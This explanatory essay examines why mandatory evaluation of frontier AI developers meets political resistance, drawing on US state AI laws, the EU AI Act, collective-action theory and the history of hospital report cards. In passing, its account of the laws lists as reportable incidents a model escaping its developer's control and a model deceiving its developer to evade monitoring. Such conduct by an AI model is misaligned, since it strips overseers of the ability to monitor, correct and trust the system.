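# Why mandatory evaluation of AI developers meets political resistance

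## What is an evaluation regime, and what must AI developers do today?

An evaluation regime is a standing set of rules on what to measure about an organisation, who measures it, how often, who sees the results and what follows from them. Governments run such regimes for many things, including hospitals, schools and car exhausts. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that begin to build one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted its own rules in 2024. Laws of this kind tend to stall in committee, lose their strongest clauses before they are signed, or be repealed some years later, even where most people stand to gain from them.

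### Evaluation, audit, disclosure and licensing

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, to test whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, a tester builds a small imitation of a company's computer network, with no internet connection, and leaves a security flaw and a hidden file in it. The tester gives the model a command line, tells it to fetch the file, repeats the attempt many times on increasingly difficult networks, and counts the successes. The tester may also check whether people who know little about hacking get further with the model than without it. To judge from these results whether the model is safe to release, someone must also decide what score is too high.

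An audit checks whether an organisation did what a rule, or its own published promise, required. An auditor can do this without testing the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, requires a yearly audit, in which the auditor must report whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law's duties on planning and publication, and must assess the company's internal controls. A developer that set itself lax limits and kept to them could pass this audit.

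Disclosure is a duty to provide information. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe the form that regulators use, in which a government compels companies or agencies to publish information in a standard format to reduce a particular risk. They distinguish this from freedom-of-information law, which opens government files as an end in itself, and from conventional regulation, which enforces rules and standards. One of their examples is the American requirement to print calories on menus, which leaves diners, rather than officials, to decide whether a dish has too many.

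Licensing makes an activity illegal until an authority permits it. New York and Illinois will instead require what amounts to registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid towards the cost of oversight. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nobody in the state office judges the model.

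### Five marks of a disclosure regime

Plenty of organisations publish data about themselves without being under a disclosure regime. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, give five marks of the real thing, which they credit to a 2001 paper sponsored by a Harvard institute:

- Disclosure is mandatory.
- The information is standardised, so that readers can compare one organisation with another.
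- It identifies the organisation by name.
- It comes at regular intervals.
- Its main purpose is to reduce risk.

California's law, SB 53, has most of these. A large developer must publish its safety plans on its website, review them every year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law is meant to reduce "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

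California's SB 53 is weakest on standardisation. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Yet each developer writes its own plan, picks its own tests and sets the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. Two companies can therefore both obey the law and publish results that readers cannot compare.

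### The steps from voluntary testing to approval

Evaluation regimes differ in how much control they leave to the developer, and voluntary testing leaves the most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, relies on voluntary agreements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, known as pre-deployment evaluation. The developer commits staff time and shares some confidential information with the testers. It still decides what to do about a bad result, and no statute requires it to submit its next model.

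The next step is a published safety framework, in which a developer states the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Once a law requires one, the developer can no longer keep its standards private or loosen them quietly. In California, it must publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons, and may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. In New York, under the final text from the New York State Senate, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, so even the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Because the developer writes the framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep its promises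 modest.

Incident reporting takes away developers' control over whether the state learns of bad news. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover the same events, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records law and the public sees only anonymised totals, so developers can still keep the details from customers and rivals.

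Under a compulsory third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the government decides whether the developer kept its promises. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must post a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days. However, the developer keeps some control over the audit. It chooses and pays the auditor, and it may require the auditor to read sensitive files on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

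Under compulsory government testing, a developer cannot choose who tests its system and loses much of its say over what the tests cover. It also has to let officials probe a commercially valuable system on the government's terms. None of the three state laws goes this far. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported.

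The strictest step is approval before release, where the developer no longer decides whether to release a model. Under every weaker step, a company may still release a model that did badly, as long as it has done the required testing and reporting. Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models in a September 2026 draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a power can be milder than a licence if developers may release a model unless officials object. An understaffed office would then delay no releases, whereas it would delay all of them if developers had to wait for approval.

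Laws do not follow these steps in strict order. Illinois will require incident reports a year before it requires frameworks. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do so in-house.

### What is in force today

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Their heaviest duties apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU's strictest duties start at a computing threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models exceeded the state threshold, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen more fell between the EU and state thresholds. The number of companies covered by the state laws may be higher, because outsiders can only estimate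 these figures and a developer is covered as soon as it starts training a model meant to exceed the threshold.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives start dates of 1 January 2026 for California's law and 1 January 2027 for New York's and Illinois's. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and Public.Law's copy of the state code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), still listed the 2027 date when checked on 10 November. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, but its audit requirement does not start until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

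Under Article 113 of the EU's AI Act, the Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Signatories accept outside evaluation of their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

At the federal level, the United States has an accord and draft legislation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories to the accord of 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The House draft of June 2026 would require audits twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill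 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Because of preemption, the measures in the last row of the table could undo much of those in the first three.

| Arrangement | Strongest step | Main duties | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
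| California, SB 53 | Incident reporting | Publish a framework and a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reporting | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Enacted, not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Compulsory third-party audit | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Enacted, not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
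| EU, AI Act | Incident reporting | Evaluate the model, in-house or outside; assess and reduce risks; report incidents; keep the model secure | In force since 2 August 2025; Code of Practice voluntary |
| US accord | Voluntary outside audit | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee to read the auditors' reports | Signed 29 September 2026; no legal force |
| Bills before Congress | Power to block release (Senate draft) | House draft: audits twice a year; Senate draft: a duty of care | Proposed only |

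### Why compare AI with hospitals, schools and cars?

The oldest American law in the table has been in force for eleven months, too short a time to learn how such rules work in the long run. Governments have decades of experience with evaluating hospitals, schools and cars. In each case, a government required organisations to be measured in ways that could embarrass them, and those organisations knew far more about their own work than the patients, parents or drivers who might use the results. The three cases also fall on different steps. Hospital report cards mainly involve disclosure, school accountability laws attach consequences to the scores, and emissions rules go as far as approval, since a carmaker cannot lawfully sell a new model that has not passed.

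Disclosure rules can also encourage gaming, which means improving a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Weil and colleagues note that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming in. An AI developer that knows which cyberattack tests count could game its results too.

The older regimes differ mainly in that they measured known harms in mature industries. Patients had died after surgery and exhaust fumes had polluted the air long before anyone had to publish figures, and statisticians could check a hospital's rating against its deaths. A test of whether an AI model could help kill more than 50 people is a proxy for an event that everyone hopes to prevent, and there is no long record of such events to check the test against. Models also change from one release to the next,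 much faster than operating theatres or engines do.

Opponents of mandatory testing can cite Weil and colleagues, who generally favour disclosure but advise governments to use other tools when there are no consensus metrics, when the risk is hard to communicate clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. Each of those conditions arguably holds for frontier AI. But the alternatives they name include standards, for cases where a government wants particular safety practices, and bans, for hazards the public should not be exposed to at all. Both are stricter on developers than disclosure is, so the lack of good metrics does not by itself justify lighter rules.

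## Why can a small group block a measure that benefits most people?

A law that forces organisations to publish their scores tends to help many people a little and hurt a few organisations a lot. Such diffuse gains give nobody much reason to campaign for the law, while the concentrated losses give each of those organisations a reason to fight it. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why the small group so often wins, even when the larger group would gain more in total.

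### Olson's argument in numbers

A hypothetical law would make five firms submit to testing and publish the results. Each firm would lose $100 million, and each of 200 million people would gain $5 from safer products, so the gains would total $1 billion and the losses $500 million. If a $20 million lobbying campaign would defeat the bill, any one of the firms could pay for it alone and still come out $80 million ahead. Even if the campaign might fail, it would be worth the money to that firm as long as it raised the chance of defeating the bill by more than 20 percentage points.

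A citizen who paid for a $20 million counter-campaign alone would get only $5 back. A collection would need just ten cents from each person, but people would enjoy the safer products whether or not they contributed, and no one's ten cents would noticeably change the outcome. If the bill's chances rose in proportion to the money raised, a donor could expect to get back a quarter of a millionth of a dollar for each dollar given. So the collection fails, although everyone would be $4.90 better off if it succeeded.

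In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group will not voluntarily work for a shared aim, even if they all agree on the aim and how to reach it. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, a few members are less likely to gain enough to act on their own, and organising everyone costs more. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay for the whole effort, and "latent" if no member's contribution would noticeably affect any other member. The five firms are a privileged group and the 200 million citizens are a latent one. Groups between these two types are small enough for members to see who is shirking, and they may or may not manage to act.

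Olson drew much of his evidence from American lobbying. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers were far more numerous but had no comparable organizations. This evidence fits his theory, but it does not show how often the small associations got the policies they wanted.

Olson's case of the American Farm Bureau Federation is more telling, because the federation lost members while it was winning laws that farmers liked. Farmers who joined a local farm bureau got priority access to the county agent, a publicly funded adviser on farming methods. In 1921 the federation had 466,000 members. An agreement then limited the work that agents could do for the bureaus, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000. Olson concluded that farmers had been paying for the advice rather than the lobbying. Farm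 incomes had also collapsed after 1920, which gave farmers another reason to stop paying dues.

Olson used the term "selective incentives" for rewards that go only to those who join, such as the agent's advice. They matter here because the organisations or people being measured are sometimes numerous. Teachers are numerous enough to be a latent group, but a union that already offers them legal help can lobby for them at little extra cost. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), the political scientist James Q. Wilson reasoned that if airlines try to capture the agency that regulates them, teachers will try to capture the Department of Education. Capture means that a regulated industry or profession gains control of the rules or the body that enforces them.

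Olson did not think that business always wins. A single industry may contain only a few firms, but business as a whole is a large latent group, and he noted that it had failed to stop social-welfare laws and progressive taxation. A measurement law aimed at one small industry may therefore meet more effective opposition than a law covering every employer. Narrowing a bill to spare small firms also makes it easier for the remaining firms to organise against it.

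### Wilson's four kinds of politics

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, Wilson sorted policies into four categories by how widely their costs and benefits are spread. The table uses his names for the categories, as given in *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book. The examples come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching page.

| Costs | Benefits | Kind of politics | Example | Who tends to organise |
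|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian | Increases in welfare spending | Neither side |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Telecommunications policy | Both sides |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client | River and harbour projects | Supporters |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial | Closing a tax loophole | Opponents |

Most measurement laws belong in the last row. In *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), Fung, Graham and Weil put disclosure laws there because the few organisations that must disclose their results bear the cost, while the benefits go to a large, scattered group of people who use the information, such as shoppers or investors. Wilson called the politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to take up the cause of people who have not organised. This policy entrepreneur may be a senator, a campaigner or an official, and is rewarded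 with votes, fame or the satisfaction of winning.

Wilson also pointed out that the American system gives opponents many places to object. A bill must get through committees, two chambers and a president or governor, and the resulting law must then survive rule-making, budgets and lawsuits. A measure with an independent 80% chance of surviving each of five such points would have about a 33% chance of surviving all five.

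Opponents who cannot defeat a bill can still weaken it. When Congress required American factories to report their toxic pollution, manufacturers and the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency opposed the requirement. The resulting compromise covered a limited number of chemicals and companies, and it let firms estimate their releases and change their estimation methods without notice. Firms had to report how many pounds they released, but they did not have to assess how toxic the chemicals were or how many people were exposed to them.

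*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of The Political Analyst's Toolkit, argues against Wilson's scheme that politics determines who bears the costs, so an explanation cannot start from how they are distributed. The chapter instead sorts policies by which side has organised. In the five-firm example, a legislature could compensate the firms from general taxes. That would cost each citizen $2.50, leave them with a net gain of $2.50, and remove the firms' reason to fight. But compensation would work badly for a measurement law. Taxpayers can reasonably cover the cost of running the tests, but if they also compensated a firm for customers it lost because of a bad score, the firm would have little reason to improve.

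### Why some firms ask for regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and get it designed mainly for their own benefit. He treated plainly burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, and an industry with political influence can use that power to keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Voters put up with this because each favour costs them too little to justify the effort of finding out about it.

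Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. If the railways had influenced the limits, states where the average rail haul was short should have had stricter ones. He found this pattern, and also found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were better. The three factors explained half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The finding on roads could also reflect concern for the public, since heavy trucks damage poor surfaces. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

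A 1983 argument by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman applies more directly to measurement. They pointed out that a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. If a compulsory audit costs every firm $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the audit, while one with $100 million spends 10% and may have to raise its prices or close. The large company gains if it earns more than $10 million a year from the customers it picks up. Lawmakers can remove much of this advantage by exempting small firms, as the three state AI laws do for their heaviest duties.

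*Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) reviewed several environmental laws that had business support. In 1977, producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists to press for rules requiring power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. American makers of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, endorsed an international agreement to limit the gases once the companies saw that scarcity would bring windfall profits. The economist Bruce Yandle calls such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", because both groups support a ban on Sunday drinking, Baptists on moral grounds and bootleggers because it shuts their legal competitors for a day.

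A firm that profits from a law did not necessarily bring it about. Melnick thought that such firms, the "bootleggers," usually had less influence than the activists who supported the law on principle. The coal producers could not have won without the environmentalists, and Congress eventually taxed away the CFC makers' windfall.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Olson and Stigler to warn that companies the size of Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to restrain them. He prefers to govern AI through general law, such as liability for harm and the law of fraud. His warning is a good reason to look at who drafts an AI testing law and whom it exempts. It does not show that large companies will want such a law, because a bad test result could hurt them more than weaker rivals would help them.

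### Nobody knows the scores beforehand

The argument so far assumes that each party knows what it stands to gain or lose. DeLong reports that the legal scholar Peter Schuck questioned this assumption in his own review of Wilson's book, asking what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Measurement laws are an extreme case, since people measure things to find out what they do not yet know. A hospital may sincerely believe that it is better than average and learn from its first published score that it is not.

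Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that uncertainty of this kind can defeat a reform that most people would support once they had it. They were writing about trade policy, but their reasoning carries over. Suppose that ten firms vote on whether to accept a public rating. Four already know that they will do well and gain 5 each. Among the other six, two will gain 5 and four will lose 5, but none knows which group it is in. Each of the six therefore expects

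(2 × 5 − 4 × 5) ÷ 6 = −10 ÷ 6 ≈ −1.7.

All six vote no, and the rating fails by six votes to four. If it had gone ahead, six of the ten firms would have gained 5 each and the other four would have lost 5 each, for a total gain of 10, and a majority would have voted to keep it. No firm made a mistake, and the result does not depend on risk aversion.

This kind of uncertainty favours leaving things as they are, because firms learn a rating's effects only by adopting it. They can vote out a rating that turns out to hurt most of them, but they never find out if one they rejected would have helped most of them.

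A trial with confidential scores might break the deadlock. In the example, the two uncertain firms that stood to gain would learn this and change sides, and the rating would pass by six votes to four. But a trial can also create opponents. If those two firms stood to gain 15 instead of 5, each of the six uncertain firms would expect to gain about 1.7 before any trial, and all ten firms would vote for the rating. After a trial, four of the six would know they were going to lose and would have reason to oppose the rating.

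The example is closer to how a trade association decides whether to support or oppose a bill, since legislatures do not put such questions to a vote of the firms. League tables make support even less likely. If a table moves customers from the bottom half of an industry to the top half, and each firm thinks it is equally likely to land in either, the expected gains and losses cancel out. Even a small charge for testing then makes every firm expect a net loss.

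It is also uncertain who will benefit. The Political Analyst's Toolkit gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not know who they are. The same is true of patients who will one day avoid a bad surgeon because of a published death rate.

### Would good performers publish anyway?

Opponents of mandatory disclosure can reply that a law is unnecessary because good performers will publish without one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If no firm publishes its score, customers assume each firm is average and pay $50. A firm that scores 90 can then earn $40 more by publishing, and every other firm above 50 also gains by doing so. Once those firms publish, customers infer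 that the rest score below 50 and pay them only $25, so firms between 25 and 50 publish as well. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing.

The process stops early if publishing is expensive. If publishing costs $10 per unit sold, a firm that scores 20 gets $10 per unit after that cost. It would also get $10 without publishing, because the firms that don't publish then have an average score of 10. Firms that score below 20 therefore don't publish. If the cost is $50, no firm publishes.

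Unraveling also requires customers to notice when a firm publishes no score, to trust the scores that other firms publish, and to believe that the silent firm knows its own score. If a firm may never have run the test, customers can learn little from its silence, so a firm that suspects it would score badly is better off not testing.

Disclosures can also be hard to compare. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* describes how American conglomerates in the 1960s picked accounting methods that hid the full cost of their mergers. Investors had been able to see the profits of each product line when the lines belonged to separate companies, but the conglomerates reported only combined figures. Investors had large sums at stake and good reason to distrust companies that withheld information, but the Securities and Exchange Commission still had to make companies disclose the figures by product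 line.

Firms do not know their scores in Fernandez and Rodrik's argument, but they do in Grossman's and Milgrom's. An opponent of a testing law therefore cannot easily claim both that firms do not know how they will score and that the market already makes the good ones publish their results. Where firms have not run the tests, the case for requiring testing is stronger than the case for requiring publication, because once customers know that a result exists, refusing to show it starts to look bad.

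### How well does the theory hold up?

Wilson acknowledged that, given the odds, "it may seem astonishing that regulation of this sort is ever passed". Yet Congress passed many such laws from the late 1960s onwards. Melnick cites studies showing that environmental rules became stricter over time and that the EPA remained adversarial towards the companies it regulated.

A crisis can help such a measure pass. Fung, Graham and Weil trace toxic pollution reporting to the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, and rollover ratings for cars to a wave of deaths in sport utility vehicles. Millions of people learn of a disaster at the same time, so legislators fear that voters will notice how they act. But the public soon loses interest. The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulators begin with a crusading spirit and end by surrendering to the companies they regulate. Fung and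 colleagues note an exception in American financial disclosure, which Congress created after the crash of 1929. It survived the prosperous years after the Second World War, even though executives had a strong interest in getting rid of it.

Policy entrepreneurs can keep electoral pressure on legislators between crises. According to Melnick's essay, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader labelled legislators' votes as pro- or anti-consumer, and journalists and rival candidates spread the labels. He did this instead of organising consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Environmental groups copied him with a "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records. The method works because it helps voters find out what their representatives did. Stigler had identified the difficulty of finding this out as the main obstacle.

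Olson's argument applies to people who act on self-interest, so ideology is harder to fit into it. People send small sums to environmental groups although each cheque makes no noticeable difference, and skilled staff work for these groups for low pay. A Sierra Club employee said of industry's lobbyists, "they're mercenaries and we're true believers". Foundations also give for reasons other than self-interest. In the five-firm example, a single foundation willing to spend $20 million could do what 200 million citizens could not, and foundation grants supplied about a third of the budgets of public-interest law firms.

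The assumption that most people would benefit also needs checking. In 1989 about 70% of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high, regardless of cost. But in *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, Melnick (2011) points out that people overwhelmingly say no when pollsters ask whether they would pay much more for petrol or electricity. A law may therefore stall because its supporters counted its benefits but not its costs. Melnick adds that by the mid-1980s both sides of environmental disputes had organised and reached a stalemate. Entrepreneurial politics had become interest-group politics, so a law's place in Wilson's table can change.

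Olson and Stigler say little about the officials who run a regime. Wilson thought regulators often act out of fear of catastrophe or ridicule. The US workplace safety agency got into more trouble over a booklet warning farmers that manure is slippery than over any of its important decisions. Ridicule like this can turn people against an agency they had never thought about. Daniel Carpenter's study of the US Food and Drug Administration traces the agency's power to its adoption of drug researchers' professional standards and to its allies in universities and the drug industry. Melnick considers the study a major challenge to interest-group theories.

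With so many additions, the theory risks explaining every outcome. Its defenders can attribute a defeat to concentrated losses, a victory to a crisis or an entrepreneur, and industry support to a wish to harm rivals. Olson saw this danger and refused to call a group "small" just because it managed to act, since that would have made his theory impossible to refute. To test the theory fairly, a researcher would have to record who expects to lose, and how much, before anyone knows how the vote will go.

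The theory would be doubtful if laws that threaten a few rich organisations regularly passed without a scandal, a prominent champion or a well-funded campaign, and then stayed effective. It would also be doubtful if industries of thousands of unorganised small firms defeated laws that threatened them as often as industries of five firms do. A single defeated bill is weak evidence for the theory, since most bills of every kind fail, and a single law passed after a disaster is equally weak evidence against it.

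## Why did some hospital report cards collapse while others lasted?

In 1900 the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman began following up every patient he treated, recording each result on a card with a code for any error that might have caused a bad one. Ten years later he started urging hospitals everywhere to compare and publish their results, including failures. According to Mason and Street's *To Publish or Not?* (2004), colleagues liked the idea at first, until Codman's confrontational style earned him a reputation as an eccentric and eventually led to him losing his job. He published the results of his own small private hospital anyway. A reviewer of 270 of his cases, in *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), called the notes "extraordinarily frank".

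Nobody in the United States published comparative figures on hospitals again until 1986. Over the following twenty years, federal officials, state health departments, employers and insurers all tried it. Some of their report cards lasted a few years and others are still published.

### The federal death rates, 1986 to 1993

The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA) ran Medicare, the public insurance programme for elderly and disabled Americans. In the mid-1980s its statisticians used billing records to list hospitals with unusually high or low death rates. They intended the lists only for peer review organisations, the contractors that checked the quality of care under Medicare. Journalists requested the lists under the Freedom of Information Act, and HCFA released them in March 1986 without briefing the hospitals. It warned that being listed did not prove poor care, but the press apparently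 ignored the warning.

Consumer groups wanted HCFA to release more information, but the agency had no plans to do so then. The Los Angeles Times' *Quality Medical Data Is Better Than Ever, Hard to Obtain* quoted Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen, who had identified 33 hospitals with abnormally high death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Of these, 24 had done fewer than 100 bypasses on Medicare patients in 1984, and at each of the 24, more than 14% of those patients had died, compared with a predicted rate of about 5%. Wolfe said they should stop operating.

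HCFA changed its mind and in December 1987 published seven volumes covering nearly 6,000 hospitals and about 10 million admissions. They gave the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission. This time hospitals saw their figures in advance, and about 45% of them sent comments, which HCFA printed.

Officials had already softened the report. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Issues Data About Hospitals' Death Rates*, Henry Krakauer, an HCFA medical officer who helped prepare the report, attributed several omissions to "political sensitivities". HCFA left out national and state averages, which would have made hospitals easier to compare. It also chose a statistical method that classed 146 hospitals, or 2.4%, as having more deaths than predicted, while another accepted method would have classed about 660 that way.

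The softening did not win over the industry. The president of the American Hospital Association said that publishing such figures was of no use to the public, and D Magazine quoted the American Medical Association as calling the data "primitive and inadequate at best". Some critics had scored well. Kaiser, a Californian health group, had fewer deaths from acute heart disease than predicted at eight of its 22 hospitals, but its director of special studies thought the data "probably of very limited value".

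### Risk adjustment

The argument was mostly about risk adjustment, which accounts for how ill a hospital's patients were when they arrived. Statisticians work out how many of the same patients would have died at an average hospital, then compare that number with the actual deaths. In the invented example below, 5% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk patients die at an average hospital.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
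|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 200 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 800 |
| Expected deaths | 40 + 40 = 80 | 10 + 160 = 170 |
| Actual deaths | 100 | 150 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.25 | 0.88 |

Hospital B is the better hospital, even though its raw death rate is 15% and Hospital A's is 10%. B had 12% fewer deaths than an average hospital would have had with the same patients, while A had 25% more.

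The adjustment works only if the records show who was at high risk. HCFA's billing data gave each patient's age, sex, previous admissions and other illnesses, but not how severe the main illness was. Suppose the records in the example did not distinguish the two groups. Statisticians would then expect the overall average of 12.5%, or 125 deaths, at each hospital. A would score 0.80 and B would score 1.20, so patients who relied on the published table would choose A, the worse hospital. Hospitals that took the sickest patients had good reason to complain about such a table, but bad hospitals could make the same complaint.

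A small hospital can also have a bad year by chance. HCFA dealt with this by publishing a range of predicted death rates. For one Californian hospital that had 33 Medicare patients with severe chronic heart disease, the prediction ran from 12% to 42%, so between 4 and 13 of them could have died without putting the hospital outside the range.

### Who ended the federal releases, and why?

Berwick and Wald (1990) surveyed a national sample of hospital leaders about the 1987 release and received 195 replies, a response rate of 78%. The data were rated "poor", the lowest possible rating, by 70% of respondents for usefulness to their own hospital, by 85% for usefulness to consumers, and by 54% for accuracy. Only 31% said they had used the data internally. Leaders of hospitals with low death rates were as hostile as the rest, which is hard to explain if only hospitals that score badly on a measure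 oppose it. They may have thought the data were bad, or feared the next year's figures. Hospitals with high death rates were more likely to report that the release had caused them problems, but also more likely to have used the data.

Patients hardly reacted to the death rates HCFA published. *Death and reputation* (Mennemeyer, Morrisey and Howard, 1997) found that when a hospital had twice as many deaths as HCFA expected, the number of patients it discharged was lower by less than one a week in the first year. Press reports of a single unexpected death were associated with an average fall of 9% in discharges within a year. Hospitals were therefore right to fear bad publicity, but a statistical table in a government volume produced very little of it.

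Bruce Vladeck stopped the releases after he took over HCFA in May 1993. He had previously run the United Hospital Fund, a New York charity, and co-written *Consumers and hospital use*, a 1988 article on what its title called the "death list". By 1993 the annual report filled 55 volumes. Vladeck held it back, telling the Associated Press, "I'd rather give out no data than crummy data", and said the figures did not properly allow for the problems of inner-city hospitals. GAO's *Health Care Reform* (1994), a study by Congress's auditors, gives a similar official reason, doubts about the reliability of the risk adjustment.

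Klein, in an article for the Commonwealth Fund, a health-care foundation, instead attributes the decision to an intense backlash from hospitals. The two explanations are compatible, since hospitals had fought the figures for seven years and their main technical objection was sound. But HCFA could have answered that objection by collecting better data, as New York State was already doing for heart surgery. Vladeck's decision left the public without the figures for more than a decade.

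Vladeck was free to end the releases because HCFA had published the death rates by choice. American Banker's *Health care chief's stand would be welcome at FDIC*, a column that applauded him, contrasted this with the Federal Reserve, which a statute required to release mortgage lending data, however flawed. The column also noted how little reaction there was, with about eight column inches in The Washington Post and apparently no member of Congress accusing Vladeck of a cover-up. Hospitals had organised against the releases, and few of the patients they were meant for knew enough about them to object when they ended.

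### Cleveland's bargain

In Cleveland, Ohio, employers who paid for their workers' health insurance had a better reason than individual patients to care about hospital quality, because their costs were rising by more than 10% a year. In 1989 they joined with hospitals and doctors to found Cleveland Health Quality Choice. Under its "Buy Right" principle, employers promised to favour the hospitals with the best results, and hospitals supplied their data in the hope of winning more patients.

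The Cleveland programme compared 27 hospitals on deaths, length of stay, caesarean sections and patient satisfaction. It avoided HCFA's main mistake by paying for detailed clinical systems, chosen by local doctors, to adjust for risk. Its first report appeared in April 1993, according to *Cleveland's Five-Year Experience with Public Reporting of Hospital Quality Performance Measurements* (Harper, 1999). Harper, who directed the programme, says its founders decided to publish a version for consumers because they feared a hospital with good scores would leak them to the press.

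In early 1999 the Cleveland Clinic and its affiliated hospitals left the report-card programme. "The biggest issue really is that nobody used it," said John Clough, the Clinic's chairman of health affairs (*Cleveland Clinic, related hospitals pull out of report-card project*). The Clinic was spending $2 million a year on the data, and when it asked the companies and insurers it had contracts with, almost all said they did not use the reports. The programme closed before the end of the year, although 18 hospitals had remained and 16 of them relied on it for accreditation.

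Patrick Casey, who ran a coalition of about 70 employers, replied that employers did use the reports, and suspected that the Clinic had "other reasons" for leaving. One possible reason was the risk model, which the Clinic had long argued was unfair to hospitals that took the most severely ill patients, including some transferred from elsewhere. Harper answered that his staff had tested extra risk factors and found that they did not change the results. Another possible reason was that the programme was about to publish deaths within 30 days, including those after patients went home, and employers were ready to pay a surcharge for the work. Clough said that the Clinic would probably have stayed if risk adjustment had been the only problem.

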